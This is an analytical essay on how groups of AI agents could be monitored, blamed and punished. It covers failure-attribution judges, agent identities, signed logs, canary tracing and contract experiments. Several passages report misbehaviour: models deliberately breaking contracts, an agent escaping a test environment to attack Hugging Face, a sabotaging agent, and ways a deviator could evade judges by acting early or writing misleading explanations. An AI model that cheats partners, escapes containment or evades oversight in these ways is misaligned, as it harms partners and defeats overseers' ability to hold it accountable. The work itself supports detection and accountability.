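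Public estimates are not that precise. According to data from the analytics firm Sensor Tower, cited in PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits* (2026), ChatGPT's share of global users first fell below 50% in March 2026 and was down to 46.4% by the end of May. Gemini had 27.7% and Claude 10.3%. These are overall shares, not shares of buyers or sellers in a particular market. Shaki and colleagues say their proof extends to shares that vary at random, even over time, as long as everyone knows the probabilities.

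**One provider per client.** Many people consult several providers. According to Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026), about half of American adults use a chatbot, and the percentages for the individual chatbots add up to 116%, which means more than two chatbots per user on average. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, a late-2025 survey by Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), 82% of active users had used at least two in the past six months, though the respondents came mainly from technology forums and professional networks. Providers also want to keep clients who can leave, so the planners' provider might hesitate to get its own drivers fined for the sake of its planners.

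People follow AI advice only partly. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 employees in South Korea to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products. Each then saw either an aggressive or a conservative portfolio, both recommended by AI models from 2024. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over to the final choices. Most participants moved towards the advice, but those who revised their choices moved only about halfway.

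Newer models don't necessarily have more influence. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity. Those who first discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5 gave £25.80 on average and those without advice gave £30.40, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The advice in that experiment also adapted to the client. When the experimenters asked the model to make the decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 trials. In conversations where it suggested an amount, the average suggestion was £36.70. A provider whose advice depends this much on the client would find it hard to keep to an agreed pattern.

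If a known share of clients ignored all advice and behaved predictably, the providers could treat them as clients of one more provider that never changes its advice. Compliance that varies unpredictably is harder to account for. The assumption that clients follow advice fits software agents that automatically carry out a model's decisions much better than it fits people.

The protocol assumes a very large population of clients who make no mistakes. If even one client in a thousand misunderstood the advice, a test move would usually produce a slightly larger change than the provider under review could have caused alone, so test moves would clear guilty and innocent providers alike. To prevent this, the providers would have to ignore small differences. With a million clients per role and independent errors by 1% of them, the share of errors typically varies by only about 0.01 percentage points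 from round to round, so a change of 1% would still stand out.

A large population of clients therefore makes monitoring easier, because the only players to monitor are the few providers, and their clients' errors average out. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's large groups, by contrast, each additional member is another player to monitor. But clients of the same model may not make independent errors. If an update leads a model to misread a common question, many of its clients will change their behaviour at once, which will look like a deviation to the other providers.

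The providers must also see what happens in the games. A chatbot company can read what its users type, but it often doesn't learn what those users do next, let alone what the other players do.

In the theorem, the provider is a single player that considers how its advice to one client affects all the others. A deployed model usually answers each conversation separately, so to act as one player it would have to reason as if its other conversations would turn out the same way.

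Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested whether models reason like this. They told each of nine models how similar it was to the other player in a one-round prisoner's dilemma. Six models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated once similarity reached a threshold between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, its highest rate, but never cooperated at the highest similarity levels.

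Kundu and colleagues also propose an equilibrium concept in which an agent that changes its action expects each other agent to make the same change with probability b. In the contribution game, contributing is then worthwhile if 1.2b − 0.4 is positive, which requires b to exceed 1/3. The same threshold applies to the share p of a provider that advises all its clients together. In their experiments, however, similarity produced much less cooperation in a game with more than two players, so agents that run on the same model do not automatically behave like a single provider.

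The theorem assumes that providers can't tell whose advice a client followed, which may be too pessimistic for software agents. The method in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) identifies the family and size of the model behind a conversational agent 98% of the time. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) describes earlier work that distinguishes 14 models behind web-browsing agents by the actions and timings that a website records.

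If such methods worked on the burglars who named the planner, the providers could probably identify the deviator without any test moves. But *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) cautions that evidence about a model's family does not establish which version or service is running. Two providers that offer the same openly available model could therefore be impossible to tell apart. A person who reads the advice and acts on it may also leave no trace of the model.

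## How well AI systems identify the agent at fault

The theory treats evidence as signals with known probabilities. When a team of AI agents fails at a task, the evidence is a long written record of messages, searches and calculations. Since 2025, researchers have measured how often a language model that reads such a record correctly names the agent responsible. They call this task failure attribution and call the model that does it the judge.

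### Naming the agent and the step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the most widely used test, Who&When. It contains 184 records of teams of AI agents failing to answer practical questions. In 126 of the records, an algorithm assembled the team for that one question. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents.

Three experts labelled each record with the decisive error and the agent that made it. The decisive error is the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. The labelling took them 84 hours, and each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of the cases before they conferred.

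Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as the main judge. It named the agent at fault most accurately when it saw the whole record at once, but it usually found the step at fault more accurately when it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it noticed. In the longest records, it almost never found the right step.

Later work has roughly tripled accuracy in identifying the step at fault. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o but added a procedure called EMFA, which traces the earlier steps each step took information from, selects up to four candidates, and assesses whether repairing each one would have saved the task. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) got similar results from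 newer models with a simple prompt. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Judge | Agent, assembled teams | Step, assembled teams | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29 | 19 | 12 | 4 |
| GPT-4o, whole record | 51 | 14 | 53 | 4 |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time | 26 | 15 | 33 | 9 |
| GPT-4o with EMFA | 67 | 50 | 74 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI), simple prompt | 65 | 52 | 68 | 36 |
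| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic), simple prompt | 67 | 51 | 82 | 36 |

The last two rows rest on fewer records. Their percentages are consistent with test sets of 63 and 28 records, so a single Magentic-One record shifts the result by almost four points. Accuracy also depends on how the judge reads the record. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that step accuracy rose from 46% to 55% when the judge could explore a graph of how steps influenced one another instead of the raw record.

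A group that wants to punish someone needs the agent more than the step, and the judge doesn't have to be right every time. Suppose a team has n agents, the judge names the culprit with probability a, and its mistakes fall equally on the others. After every failure, the named agent pays a fine F, which the others share. An agent that deliberately causes a failure then expects to lose

aF − (1 − a)F/(n − 1) = F(na − 1)/(n − 1).

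This is positive exactly when a is above 1/n, the accuracy of a random guess. With five agents and 74% accuracy, a fine of 1.5 times the gain from causing the failure is enough to deter it. At 25% accuracy, the fine has to be 16 times the gain. Today's judges would therefore be good enough for many purposes if they did as well against deliberate deviations and their mistakes were evenly spread, but there is reason to doubt both conditions.

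### Scores that overstate the judge's skill

A judge can beat random guessing without understanding what went wrong. In the Magentic-One records, it could do so by always blaming the agent that browses the web, which makes more decisive errors than any other agent. Zheng and colleagues found that Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, identified the right agent in 61% of these records but the right step in only 7%. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports almost the same gap for GPT-4o and concludes that judges often blame the right agent for the wrong reason.

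Newer benchmarks avoid the cost of expert labels by using deliberately created errors. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by inserting an error into a successful run and keeping the result only if the task then failed. The agent at fault is therefore known for certain, but the insertion can leave traces.

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found such a trace in the runs of ALFAgent, an agent that plays text games. The agent's written reasoning stops after the inserted error, so picking the last step that contains reasoning finds the error 99.7% of the time. GPT-4.1, without special training, found it in 59% of runs. Xu and Gao then trained two small models on the benchmark's labels, and both scored almost 100%. Adding plausible reasoning after the error lowered the smaller model's accuracy by about 98 points and the larger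 one's by about 33. Judges without this training lost at most 9 points.

In their audit of a second benchmark, AFTraj, performance on inserted errors was a poor guide to performance on natural ones. A simple word-counting program that looked at one turn at a time found 66% of the inserted errors and 20% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% of the inserted errors and 55% of the natural ones. On a third benchmark, Aegis, where several agents may be at fault, accusing every agent scored about as well as GPT-4.1 on a measure that gives partial credit. GPT-4.1 named exactly the right set of agents in 21% of cases.

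Zheng and colleagues argue that models' internal activity contains more information about which agent is at fault than their answers do. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of small models to pick out the faulty step. For Qwen 2.5 7B, a small Alibaba model, the classifier found the step in 48% of the records from assembled teams, compared with 14% for the model's own best answers. But a classifier trained on labels can also learn where errors tend to occur, so the gap may partly reflect the kind of shortcut that Xu and Gao describe.

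Some failures have no decisive step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) replayed 596 failed runs of customer-service agents to look for an action after which success was no longer possible, and found one in only 11% of them. In most of the others, the agent had given up. The usual convention places the error at the point where the agent gives up, so a rule that always names the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. On the failures where replay confirmed a decisive step, the same rule did little better than chance.

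### Asking the agents themselves

Instead of one judge, a group can question the witnesses. Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026), in *POIROT*, had the agents of a team vote on who was at fault. Their hardest test used a simulated trading firm with twelve agents and three other components, such as its data feeds. In each run, the experimenters made one agent misbehave, for example by inventing a corporate scandal. A random guess among the 15 components would be right 7% of the time. The table shows how often each method named the culprit, in percent:

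| Method | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge reads the whole record | 54 | 33 | 40 |
| Each agent reviews the run alone, then votes | 85 | 83 | 67 |
| Agents read one another's reviews, then vote | 36 | 34 | 54 |
| Agents also question one another before voting | 67 | 48 | 50 |

Agents identified the culprit most accurately when they voted independently. Most reviews mentioned a harmless oddity in the trading data, which included financial results dated later than the day being simulated. Agents that voted alone usually named the culprit anyway. After reading that other agents suspected the Fundamentals Analyst, which had reported the odd data, many added it to their vote. With DeepSeek, the share of unanimous votes rose from zero to 55%, while accuracy fell by 49 points.

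Schemes that reward witnesses when their reports match can reward a false accusation. If all the witnesses expect the others to name the same conspicuous but innocent agent, they earn the reward by naming it too. Collecting the reports simultaneously prevents witnesses from copying one another, but they can still independently guess what the others will say.

The single judge's mistakes were also unevenly spread. With GPT-OSS 120B, it named the Fundamentals Analyst in 68 of the 85 runs in which something else was at fault. Its overall accuracy of 33% is far above chance, but a rule that fined whomever it named would mostly have fined the same innocent agent. Repeating the game would not correct this, because the judge would repeat the mistake. Zhang and colleagues found a more encouraging pattern in the Magentic-One records. Their judges were often wrong about individual failures but correctly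 identified the agent that caused the most failures overall.

The advantage of voting was smaller on ordinary tasks. In 121 of the Who&When records, independent votes named the right agent 48% to 55% of the time, compared with 31% to 41% for a single judge and about 36% for a random guess. Counting the votes also required knowing how many components were at fault, which a real group usually would not know. In a simulated rehabilitation clinic, the best result for the full procedure with questioning fell from 68% when there was one fault to 29% when there was more than one.

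### Missing records and deliberate sabotage

These tests differ from the problem in a repeated game. Most of the faults are accidents or errors that the experimenters inserted, and no agent gains anything by misleading the judge. The judge knows that the task failed, and it usually reads everything the agents wrote, while a player under private monitoring sees only a part.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, measured how much accuracy falls when the record is less complete. They collected 220 failed runs and recorded what information each agent or component received and what it produced. A judge that could search the full record and knew the task's correct answer named the right agent in 66% of runs and the right step in 30%. When the record contained only outputs, these figures fell to 54% and 17%. Who&When contains only outputs, and Chen and colleagues estimate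 that in at least 21% of its records even a developer could not reliably say who was at fault.

When a judge could also rerun the team from a suspected step to see what would have happened otherwise, step accuracy rose to 33%. Players in a repeated game cannot normally replay the past, though a group of software agents might be able to.

The timing of an error affects how likely a judge is to find it. In the Magentic-One runs, Chen and colleagues' judge found 52% of the decisive steps in the last third of a run but only 8% of those in the first third. An agent that wanted to do damage could therefore reduce its chance of being identified by acting early.

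A deliberate deviator could also write misleading explanations of its actions, and judges rely heavily on what a suspect writes about its own actions. When Xu and Gao removed the agent's reasoning from the ALFAgent runs, the accuracy of three untrained judges fell from 56–59% to 11–15%. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) considers the extreme case, in which no record remains of who did what. It proposes building traces of each agent's contribution into the text as the agents write it.

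One of the faults in the trading firm comes close to sabotage. The Bull Researcher, whose job is to argue for an investment, appeared to do so while undermining the case. The vote identified this agent in three of 51 runs of the full procedure, which is no better than guessing. By the formula above, no fine would deter such an agent. The agent was also following a script and had nothing to gain from escaping blame, so one with a reason to avoid detection may be even harder to identify.

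*Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026) tests deliberately malicious agents, but instructs its auditor to name a culprit even if none is obvious. An auditor that follows this instruction will accuse an innocent agent when none is malicious. Who&When contains only failed runs, so its scores don't measure how often a judge would find fault with a successful one. Naagarajan and Streif tested this with a judge based on Mistral-24B, an open model. It called 99% of 660 runs failures, so it must have misjudged most of the 64 that had succeeded.

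The benchmarks also disagree about what being at fault means. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, lets it pass. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the first agent made the decisive error, because correcting it would have saved the task. Chen and colleagues blame the checker, because the team could still have recovered until the checker let the error pass. In a repeated game, the agreement specifies what each player should do, which settles such questions. But *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that harm can result from many individually reasonable actions. In that case, even a clear agreement may not help, and only the whole set of agents can be held responsible.

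### When AI agents can punish one another

A correct accusation achieves little if the agents do not use it well. In several experiments, language-model agents could sanction one another in games similar to the contribution game, mostly with their names visible.

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), agents see what each of the others contributed and can then pay to reduce another agent's payoff. This option raised final-round contributions by about twelve tokens in the human experiments on which the study was modelled, but slightly lowered them among the AI agents. Renaming the punishment a "fee" or a "deduction" made no important difference, so the cost of the sanctions seems to explain the drop better than the wording does. Although the agents could see who had contributed least, they punished higher contributors more. Being punished in one round barely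 affected whom or how much an agent punished in the next.

Other designs also assume that the agents know whom they are punishing:

- In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), the instructions list every player's past contributions and punishments, and an agent punishes by entering a player's number.
- In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026), ten agents draw on a shared pool of 100 tokens, and each may take up to 10. The experimenters triple whatever is left and divide it equally. An agent that takes 10 tokens gains 7 overall, and the group loses 20. Agents can then pay 1 token to cost a member of their own group 2, so sanctions of 3.5 tokens are enough to cancel the gain.
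- *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) adds managers and elections, and lets the experimenters set how visible punishments are. This concerns who learns of a sanction, which is a different matter from who learns of the offence.

None of these experiments compares the same game with contributions visible and with contributions partly hidden, so they do not show how limited observation changes cooperation among AI agents. A useful comparison would also need agents that punish sensibly when they can see everything. Otherwise, hiding who contributed what might appear harmless only because the agents had not been using that information.

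Whether agents can sustain cooperation also depends on how far ahead they reason. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, studies repeated games in which everyone sees all actions. Kang proves that, under certain conditions on the game and the agents' initial beliefs, agents that learn one another's strategies and plan for later rounds eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Agents that only predict and respond to the next move reach an equilibrium of the stage game instead, so they generally cannot sustain cooperation that depends on future rewards and punishments. Simulations with Qwen 3.5-27B in five games supported these predictions. The result does not guarantee cooperation, since permanent defection is also an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

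## Identities, records and agreements for AI agents

Experimenters who let AI agents punish one another usually give each agent a fixed name and an accurate record of what the others did. Outside such experiments, somebody has to build the systems that assign names and keep records. Depending on which theorem it relies on, a group may also need a second witness to each deviation, messages that nobody can forge, a shared clock, or a trusted party that collects reports.

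### A lasting identity

A group can punish an agent in round 100 for what it did in round 1 only if the group can still recognise it. Many AI agents have no identity of their own and log in with their owner's password or an API key, a string of characters that gives anyone who has it access to a service. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, warns that audit logs then don't show whether the agent or its owner took an action.

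NIST's *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post from the US standards agency, recommends giving every agent its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it. Companies can already do this on their own systems. The SPIFFE standard issues cryptographic identities to running programs, and OAuth 2.0 lets a program act for someone with limited permissions. Work on consumers' agents is at an early stage, and an online shop may not be able to tell an agent from a human customer. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlines NIST's planned demonstration project. The project initially leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources, which are the agents a group of strangers would most need identities for.

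An identifier must also refer to the right thing. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, describes a recent meeting where internet engineers discussed how existing standards blur the difference between a piece of software and one running copy of it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends identifiers specific enough to tell identical copies apart. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) favours cryptographic identifiers, which are unique without a central registry. Other attributes can narrow down which group an agent belongs to but may not single it out.

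An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to tell whether proposals for agent identities and audit logs would work at scale. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that no technical standard yet covers delegation to agents from start to finish.

### Which faults can an agent prove to others?

The authentication keys in Tomala's protocols work only between the two players who share them. But anyone can check a digital signature, including someone who receives the message third-hand, so a signed message can serve as evidence.

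Haeberlen and Kuznetsov (2009), in *The Fault Detection Problem*, work out what such evidence can establish. In their model, each computer in a network should follow a known algorithm, and it signs every message it sends. Messages always arrive eventually, but they may take any length of time. The honest computers want a procedure that permanently accuses at least one guilty computer and never permanently accuses an honest one. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov divide faults into four classes and prove that such a procedure exists for exactly two of them:

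| Class of fault | What the honest computers can infer | Example | Does a procedure exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-observable | Perhaps nothing is wrong | A computer lies about something that only it could see | No |
| Ambiguous | Somebody is at fault, but perhaps none of the current suspects | A wrong total that may come from wrong inputs | No |
| Omission | A suspect failed to send or acknowledge a message | A computer withholds a report | Yes |
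| Commission | A suspect sent messages that no honest computer would send | A computer signs two different totals for the same round | Yes |

Honest computers can sometimes detect an ambiguous fault by considering more suspects. In one of Haeberlen and Kuznetsov's examples, computers F and H each send D a number from 1 to 10, and D sends the sum to K. If K receives 23, it cannot blame D alone, because F may have sent D a 13. But at least one of D, F and H must be at fault.

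Signed records can show whether D or F is guilty. Suppose D must keep the numbers it received and show them on request. If D can show a 13 signed by F, then F is guilty. If D can show only numbers up to 10, they cannot add up to 23, so D is guilty. If D shows nothing, it remains under suspicion.

Proving a commission fault takes at most two messages. Anyone who holds them can convince everyone else, so one witness is enough and nobody has to trust that witness. This is a large improvement on the witness reports in the earlier theorems, where a single observer's accusation might be a lie.

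Signatures don't help against a witness who invents an observation. In the quota example, only agent 1 can see that agent 3 has taken slightly too much, and agent 1's signature proves only that it made the accusation. The group could instead release supplies only after agent 3 signs a receipt for them, so that the receipts would prove it if agent 3 took too much. This approach suits agents that mostly place orders, make payments or edit shared files, because their actions already take the form of messages.

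The rules must be explicit, however. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov define a fault by comparing a computer's messages with those its algorithm would have produced. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a group could more easily prove that an agent exceeded a spending limit than that it gave bad advice.

Detection also takes many extra messages. Suppose up to f computers may be faulty. To catch contradictory statements, each message has to go to its recipient and to the same f + 1 witnesses, at least one of which is honest. In the worst case, that makes f + 2 messages for every original one. Catching omissions takes 3f + 4, because witnesses must also pass messages on and collect acknowledgements. If more than half of N computers may be faulty and all the honest ones must agree about omissions, the number rises to (N − 1)². With 100 computers, of which up to 60 may be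 faulty, the three figures are 62, 184 and 9,801. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov expect the number of messages to be much lower if the group accepts a small chance of missing a fault.

A tamper-evident log preserves such evidence. Each entry contains a short fingerprint of the one before it, and the agent regularly signs the latest entry and sends it to others. If the agent later changes an old entry, the fingerprints no longer match what it signed. PeerReview, a 2007 system by Haeberlen, Kuznetsov and Peter Druschel, irrefutably links faults to the computer responsible.

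Logging is becoming a normal requirement for AI agents. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, the AIUC-1 standard requires recording the full chain of an agent's actions. But a complete log is not necessarily tamper-evident. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues still listed as an open question how agents could keep tamper-proof logs of their actions and intent.

### Deadlines, second witnesses and collectors

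An omission is harder to prove than a contradiction because a message that hasn't arrived may still be on its way. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov note that this difficulty disappears if the group knows the longest time that messages and processing can take. The group can then establish that a message is missing and permanently suspect the culprit.

A group of AI agents could get much of this benefit from a fixed deadline and roughly synchronized clocks. Suppose every report must reach a trusted collector by noon. The collector's record then shows whether agent 3 reported on time, so agent 2 cannot falsely claim that agent 3 stayed silent. The deadline must leave enough time for honest agents with slow connections.

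Two parties often see different parts of what an agent does. The service the agent uses sees its actions, while the company that hosts its model sees the text going in and out and knows which account is paying. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an OpenAI agent that escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, and OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in its test. Nobody knew who was responsible until the two investigations connected.

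Chocron and colleagues propose a way to combine the two views:

1. The victim reports the agent to an authorised party, such as the police or a platform's abuse team.
2. That party places a distinctive signal, called a canary, where the agent will read it. This could be an unusual reference code in a support message.
3. The party sends the canary and a narrow time window to the model company, which searches its logs for a matching session and account.

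An operator who wants to avoid detection could rewrite incoming text to remove such codes. The canary can instead be something the agent needs for its task, such as a particular combination of topic and tone in a phone call. If the operator filters that out, the agent can no longer do its job properly. In tests, Chocron and colleagues identified sessions almost perfectly with simple codes when operators did not try to evade detection, and the canaries that agents needed for their tasks withstood attempts at evasion.

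The authorised party resembles the mediator in the theorems, although it only collects evidence and does not recommend actions. The protocol assumes that the model company is honest and keeps its logs. It does not cover models that operators run on their own machines. The agent must also still be running, since otherwise it cannot read a canary. A match shows only that an account's model read the canary, so the company's answer gives investigators a lead but is not enough for a verdict.

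Evidence must also reach somebody who can act on it. *Accountability in Dynamic Networks* (Vilaça and Rodrigues, 2016) studies agents who exchange messages in pairs, in synchronised rounds, over a changing network. An agent can save effort by accepting its partner's message and sending nothing back. No protocol can deter this unless the cheated partner can always get a report to a third agent who will later meet the cheat. Some file-sharing networks do not satisfy this condition because users rarely meet others with different interests.

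If the messages are worth far more than the resources used to exchange them, this condition is also sufficient. Vilaça and Rodrigues show that otherwise the potential punishers also need enough information to coordinate, to avoid punishing one offence too many times. A shared register of offences could meet the first condition, provided the cheat has to deal with the group again under the same name.

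### An agreement between two AI agents

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, by Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), tests whether AI agents keep agreements that they could profit from breaking. In its main setting, a customer and a caterer negotiate a contract in ordinary language and carry it out over 11 weeks, alternating between payments and deliveries. Both see the payments and deliveries, but only the caterer sees ingredient prices, spoilage and losses in transit.

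Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol played both roles. They reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, and about 85% of the contracts were expected to benefit both sides. In one of the settings with the most uncertain supplies, only three of the nine model pairings produced mutually beneficial contracts on average. Without prompting, the models never included clauses on what should happen if something went wrong.

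To test whether the models would keep a contract, the experimenters wrote 180 contracts and paired each model with a programmed partner. One kind of partner complied until the model broke the contract, after which the partner stopped cooperating. Against this partner, Claude Opus 5 broke the contract first in 42% of its games as the caterer, GPT-5.6 Sol in 29% and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 16%. A programmed caterer that tried to comply broke the contract first in 3%.

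As the customer, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract first in 90% of games, usually by withholding the last payment after all the food had arrived. Making contracts easier to fulfil did not reduce violations. A preliminary analysis of the models' written reasoning classed 94% of the customers' violations and 56% of the caterers' as deliberate.

The models were better at responding to a partner who cheated. When the other side broke the contract first, the models stopped complying in at least 89% of games. Some models reacted slowly, and Claude Opus 5, playing a caterer, lost about $20 on average to customers who never paid.

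Sajja and colleagues also prove that two agents who carry out the same contract again and again can sustain compliance by threatening to stop cooperating for good. The condition is the earlier one for permanent punishment under perfect monitoring. If R is a player's payoff from a contract that both keep, T the payoff from breaking it while the other complies, and P the payoff when neither complies, the discount factor δ from one contract to the next must satisfy

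δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

In the experiments, a customer who does not trade has $200. The programmed customer that complied ended with money and food worth $344 on average, and GPT-5.6 Sol with $366. If this $22 difference is close to the most that a customer can gain by cheating, a discount factor of about 0.13 is enough for the loss of future contracts to deter it. Most of the games gave the models no future contracts to lose, so their violations do not show that such contracts are hard to enforce.

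The theorem assumes that after each contract, both sides learn publicly and without error whether anyone broke it. With two players, each then also knows who did. The theorem's formula leaves out accidental violations, although the experimenters count a contract as achievable even if bad luck prevents compliance up to 5% of the time. If honest partners accidentally break 5% of their contracts and the first violation ends cooperation permanently, cooperation lasts 20 contracts on average. The partners keep 69% of the gains from cooperation when δ is 0.9 and 17% when δ is 0.99.

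A milder clause, such as one that reduces the next payment after a short delivery, could avoid most of this loss. It would work like the payments between the two workers whose output might be late or faulty. But a clause that excused shortfalls caused by spoilage would make compliance depend on something only the caterer can see, so monitoring would no longer be public.

First violations fell sharply, to between 3% and 13% of games, when the experimenters told the models not to break contracts first or that they would deal with the same partner repeatedly. With both instructions, the customers' payoffs fell towards those of the programmed customer, but the caterers earned much less than the programmed caterer.

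### Copies that deviate together

Most of the theorems allow for only one deviator at a time, but copies of the same AI model may all misread a situation in the same way, or all decide that cheating benefits them. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) ask in *How to Count AIs* whether an assistant that creates 17 copies of itself is one agent or 18.

One answer is to treat all copies with a common interest as a single player, as Shaki and colleagues do with the clients of an AI provider. A joint deviation by the copies is then a deviation by one player, which the theorems cover. The deviation may also be unprofitable. For example, if two of the three agents in the contribution game are copies and both shirk, each gets 0.6 instead of the 0.8 from full cooperation.

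Copies cause more trouble as witnesses, because two copies that make the same mistake provide only one piece of evidence. Suppose six agents form a ring and two run on the same model. If the two are next to each other, each has only one independent neighbour to report on it. If they are not, they can cut the ring in two by both blocking messages. A group with copies therefore needs more links than a group of the same size without copies, or else more distinct models.

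The group also cannot assume that copies of a model always act alike, because even very similar models did not reliably cooperate with each other in Kundu and colleagues' experiments. The cautious approach is to count all copies of a model as one witness when checking whether there are enough witnesses, but to keep a separate record of what each copy does.

### Names that an agent can replace

An agent with a bad record may be able to return under a new name. Identifiers that need no central registry make this easier, because an agent that can create one can create many. Agents may also disappear, as in Arbel and colleagues' opening story, where some of the agents involved in a break-in no longer exist when the investigation starts.

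Suppose the punishment in the contribution game applies only to the agent that shirked. If that agent can immediately rejoin as a full member under a new name, it gains 0.4 in every round and is never punished. Nash reversion still deters it, because that punishment doesn't depend on names. But under Nash reversion, a newcomer that plans to leave after one round could end cooperation for everyone else.

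The group can respond by requiring a deposit for each new name. If it catches a shirker after one round, a deposit of just over 0.4 removes the gain from shirking. If it needs 18 rounds of evidence, as in the earlier example with 100 agents, the deposit has to be about 7.2. An honest agent gets the deposit back on leaving, so with a δ of 0.99, tying up the larger deposit costs it only about 0.07 a round.

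Another remedy is to tie each agent to a person, who cannot change identity so easily. Arbel and colleagues call this thin identity and compare it to know-your-customer rules for banks. Flanagan objects that such links could let companies combine what a person's agents do in different places and learn about the person's health, finances or job search. A service can reduce this risk by checking that an agent has permission to act without learning who gave that permission. Chocron and colleagues' protocol also reduces it, because it looks for the responsible account only after somebody reports harm.

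### Punishing an agent or its owner

In a repeated game, the player who chooses the actions also suffers the punishment. But if a court fines the owner of an AI agent, the agent may lose nothing that affects its choices. *AI Identity* states that no jurisdiction has established a liability framework for autonomous agents.

If owners control their agents well, this gap matters little, because the owner is then the real player. The contract experiments suggest that owners have considerable control, since a short instruction prevented most violations. A fine would give owners a reason to include that instruction. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that a group can also decide in advance who will answer for a system, such as its owner or the person who approved its use. The group then doesn't have to find a single decisive culprit afterwards.

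Arbel and colleagues doubt that holding people responsible will be enough as agents work for longer with less supervision. They argue that the law also needs "thick identity", which divides AI systems into lasting units with stable goals that penalties can affect. They propose the "A-corp", a company that people own and AI systems run. It can hold property, sign contracts and face lawsuits. Every official action needs the company's digital certificate, so a court can trace the action to the company and its owners.

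The company gives the AI systems something to lose, because they need money and computing power to pursue any goal, and damages would reduce both. Arbel and colleagues expect the systems in charge to share control only with others that have the same goals, and they expect badly organised companies to run out of resources. Over time, the surviving companies would behave like single players with a stake in the future.

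This argument holds only if AI systems pursue long-term goals consistently enough to care about the company's resources. Nobody has yet tested it with real A-corps. Arbel and colleagues believe that voluntary adoption would not be enough, and they consider the objection that A-corps could give AI systems too much economic power.

### Reading code before acting

Software agents may be able to cooperate without watching or punishing one another. Suppose the owner of each agent in the contribution game submits a program, and every program can read the other two before it acts. One possible program contributes if the other two are identical to it and shirks otherwise.

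If all three owners submit it, everyone contributes and gets 0.8. An owner who submits anything else faces two agents that shirk, and gets at most 0. Game theorists call this a program equilibrium. It works even in a single round, because a deviation is visible in the code before anyone can profit from it.

Sajja and colleagues prove a related result for agents that always carry out their chosen plan. If the other side knows the plan before signing and would rather have no contract than be cheated, the best plan is to comply. They suggest that AI agents could sometimes learn each other's plans by simulating each other. The result does not rule out small violations. If a caterer would still profit without the last payment, a customer could openly plan to withhold it and the caterer would sign anyway.

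Comparing programs word for word is also fragile, since a single extra space would stop all three agents from contributing. Every owner needs assurance that the program shown is the one that will run, which is difficult when companies keep their models secret. Even with full access to a language model's code and parameters, it is hard to predict what the model will do by reading them.
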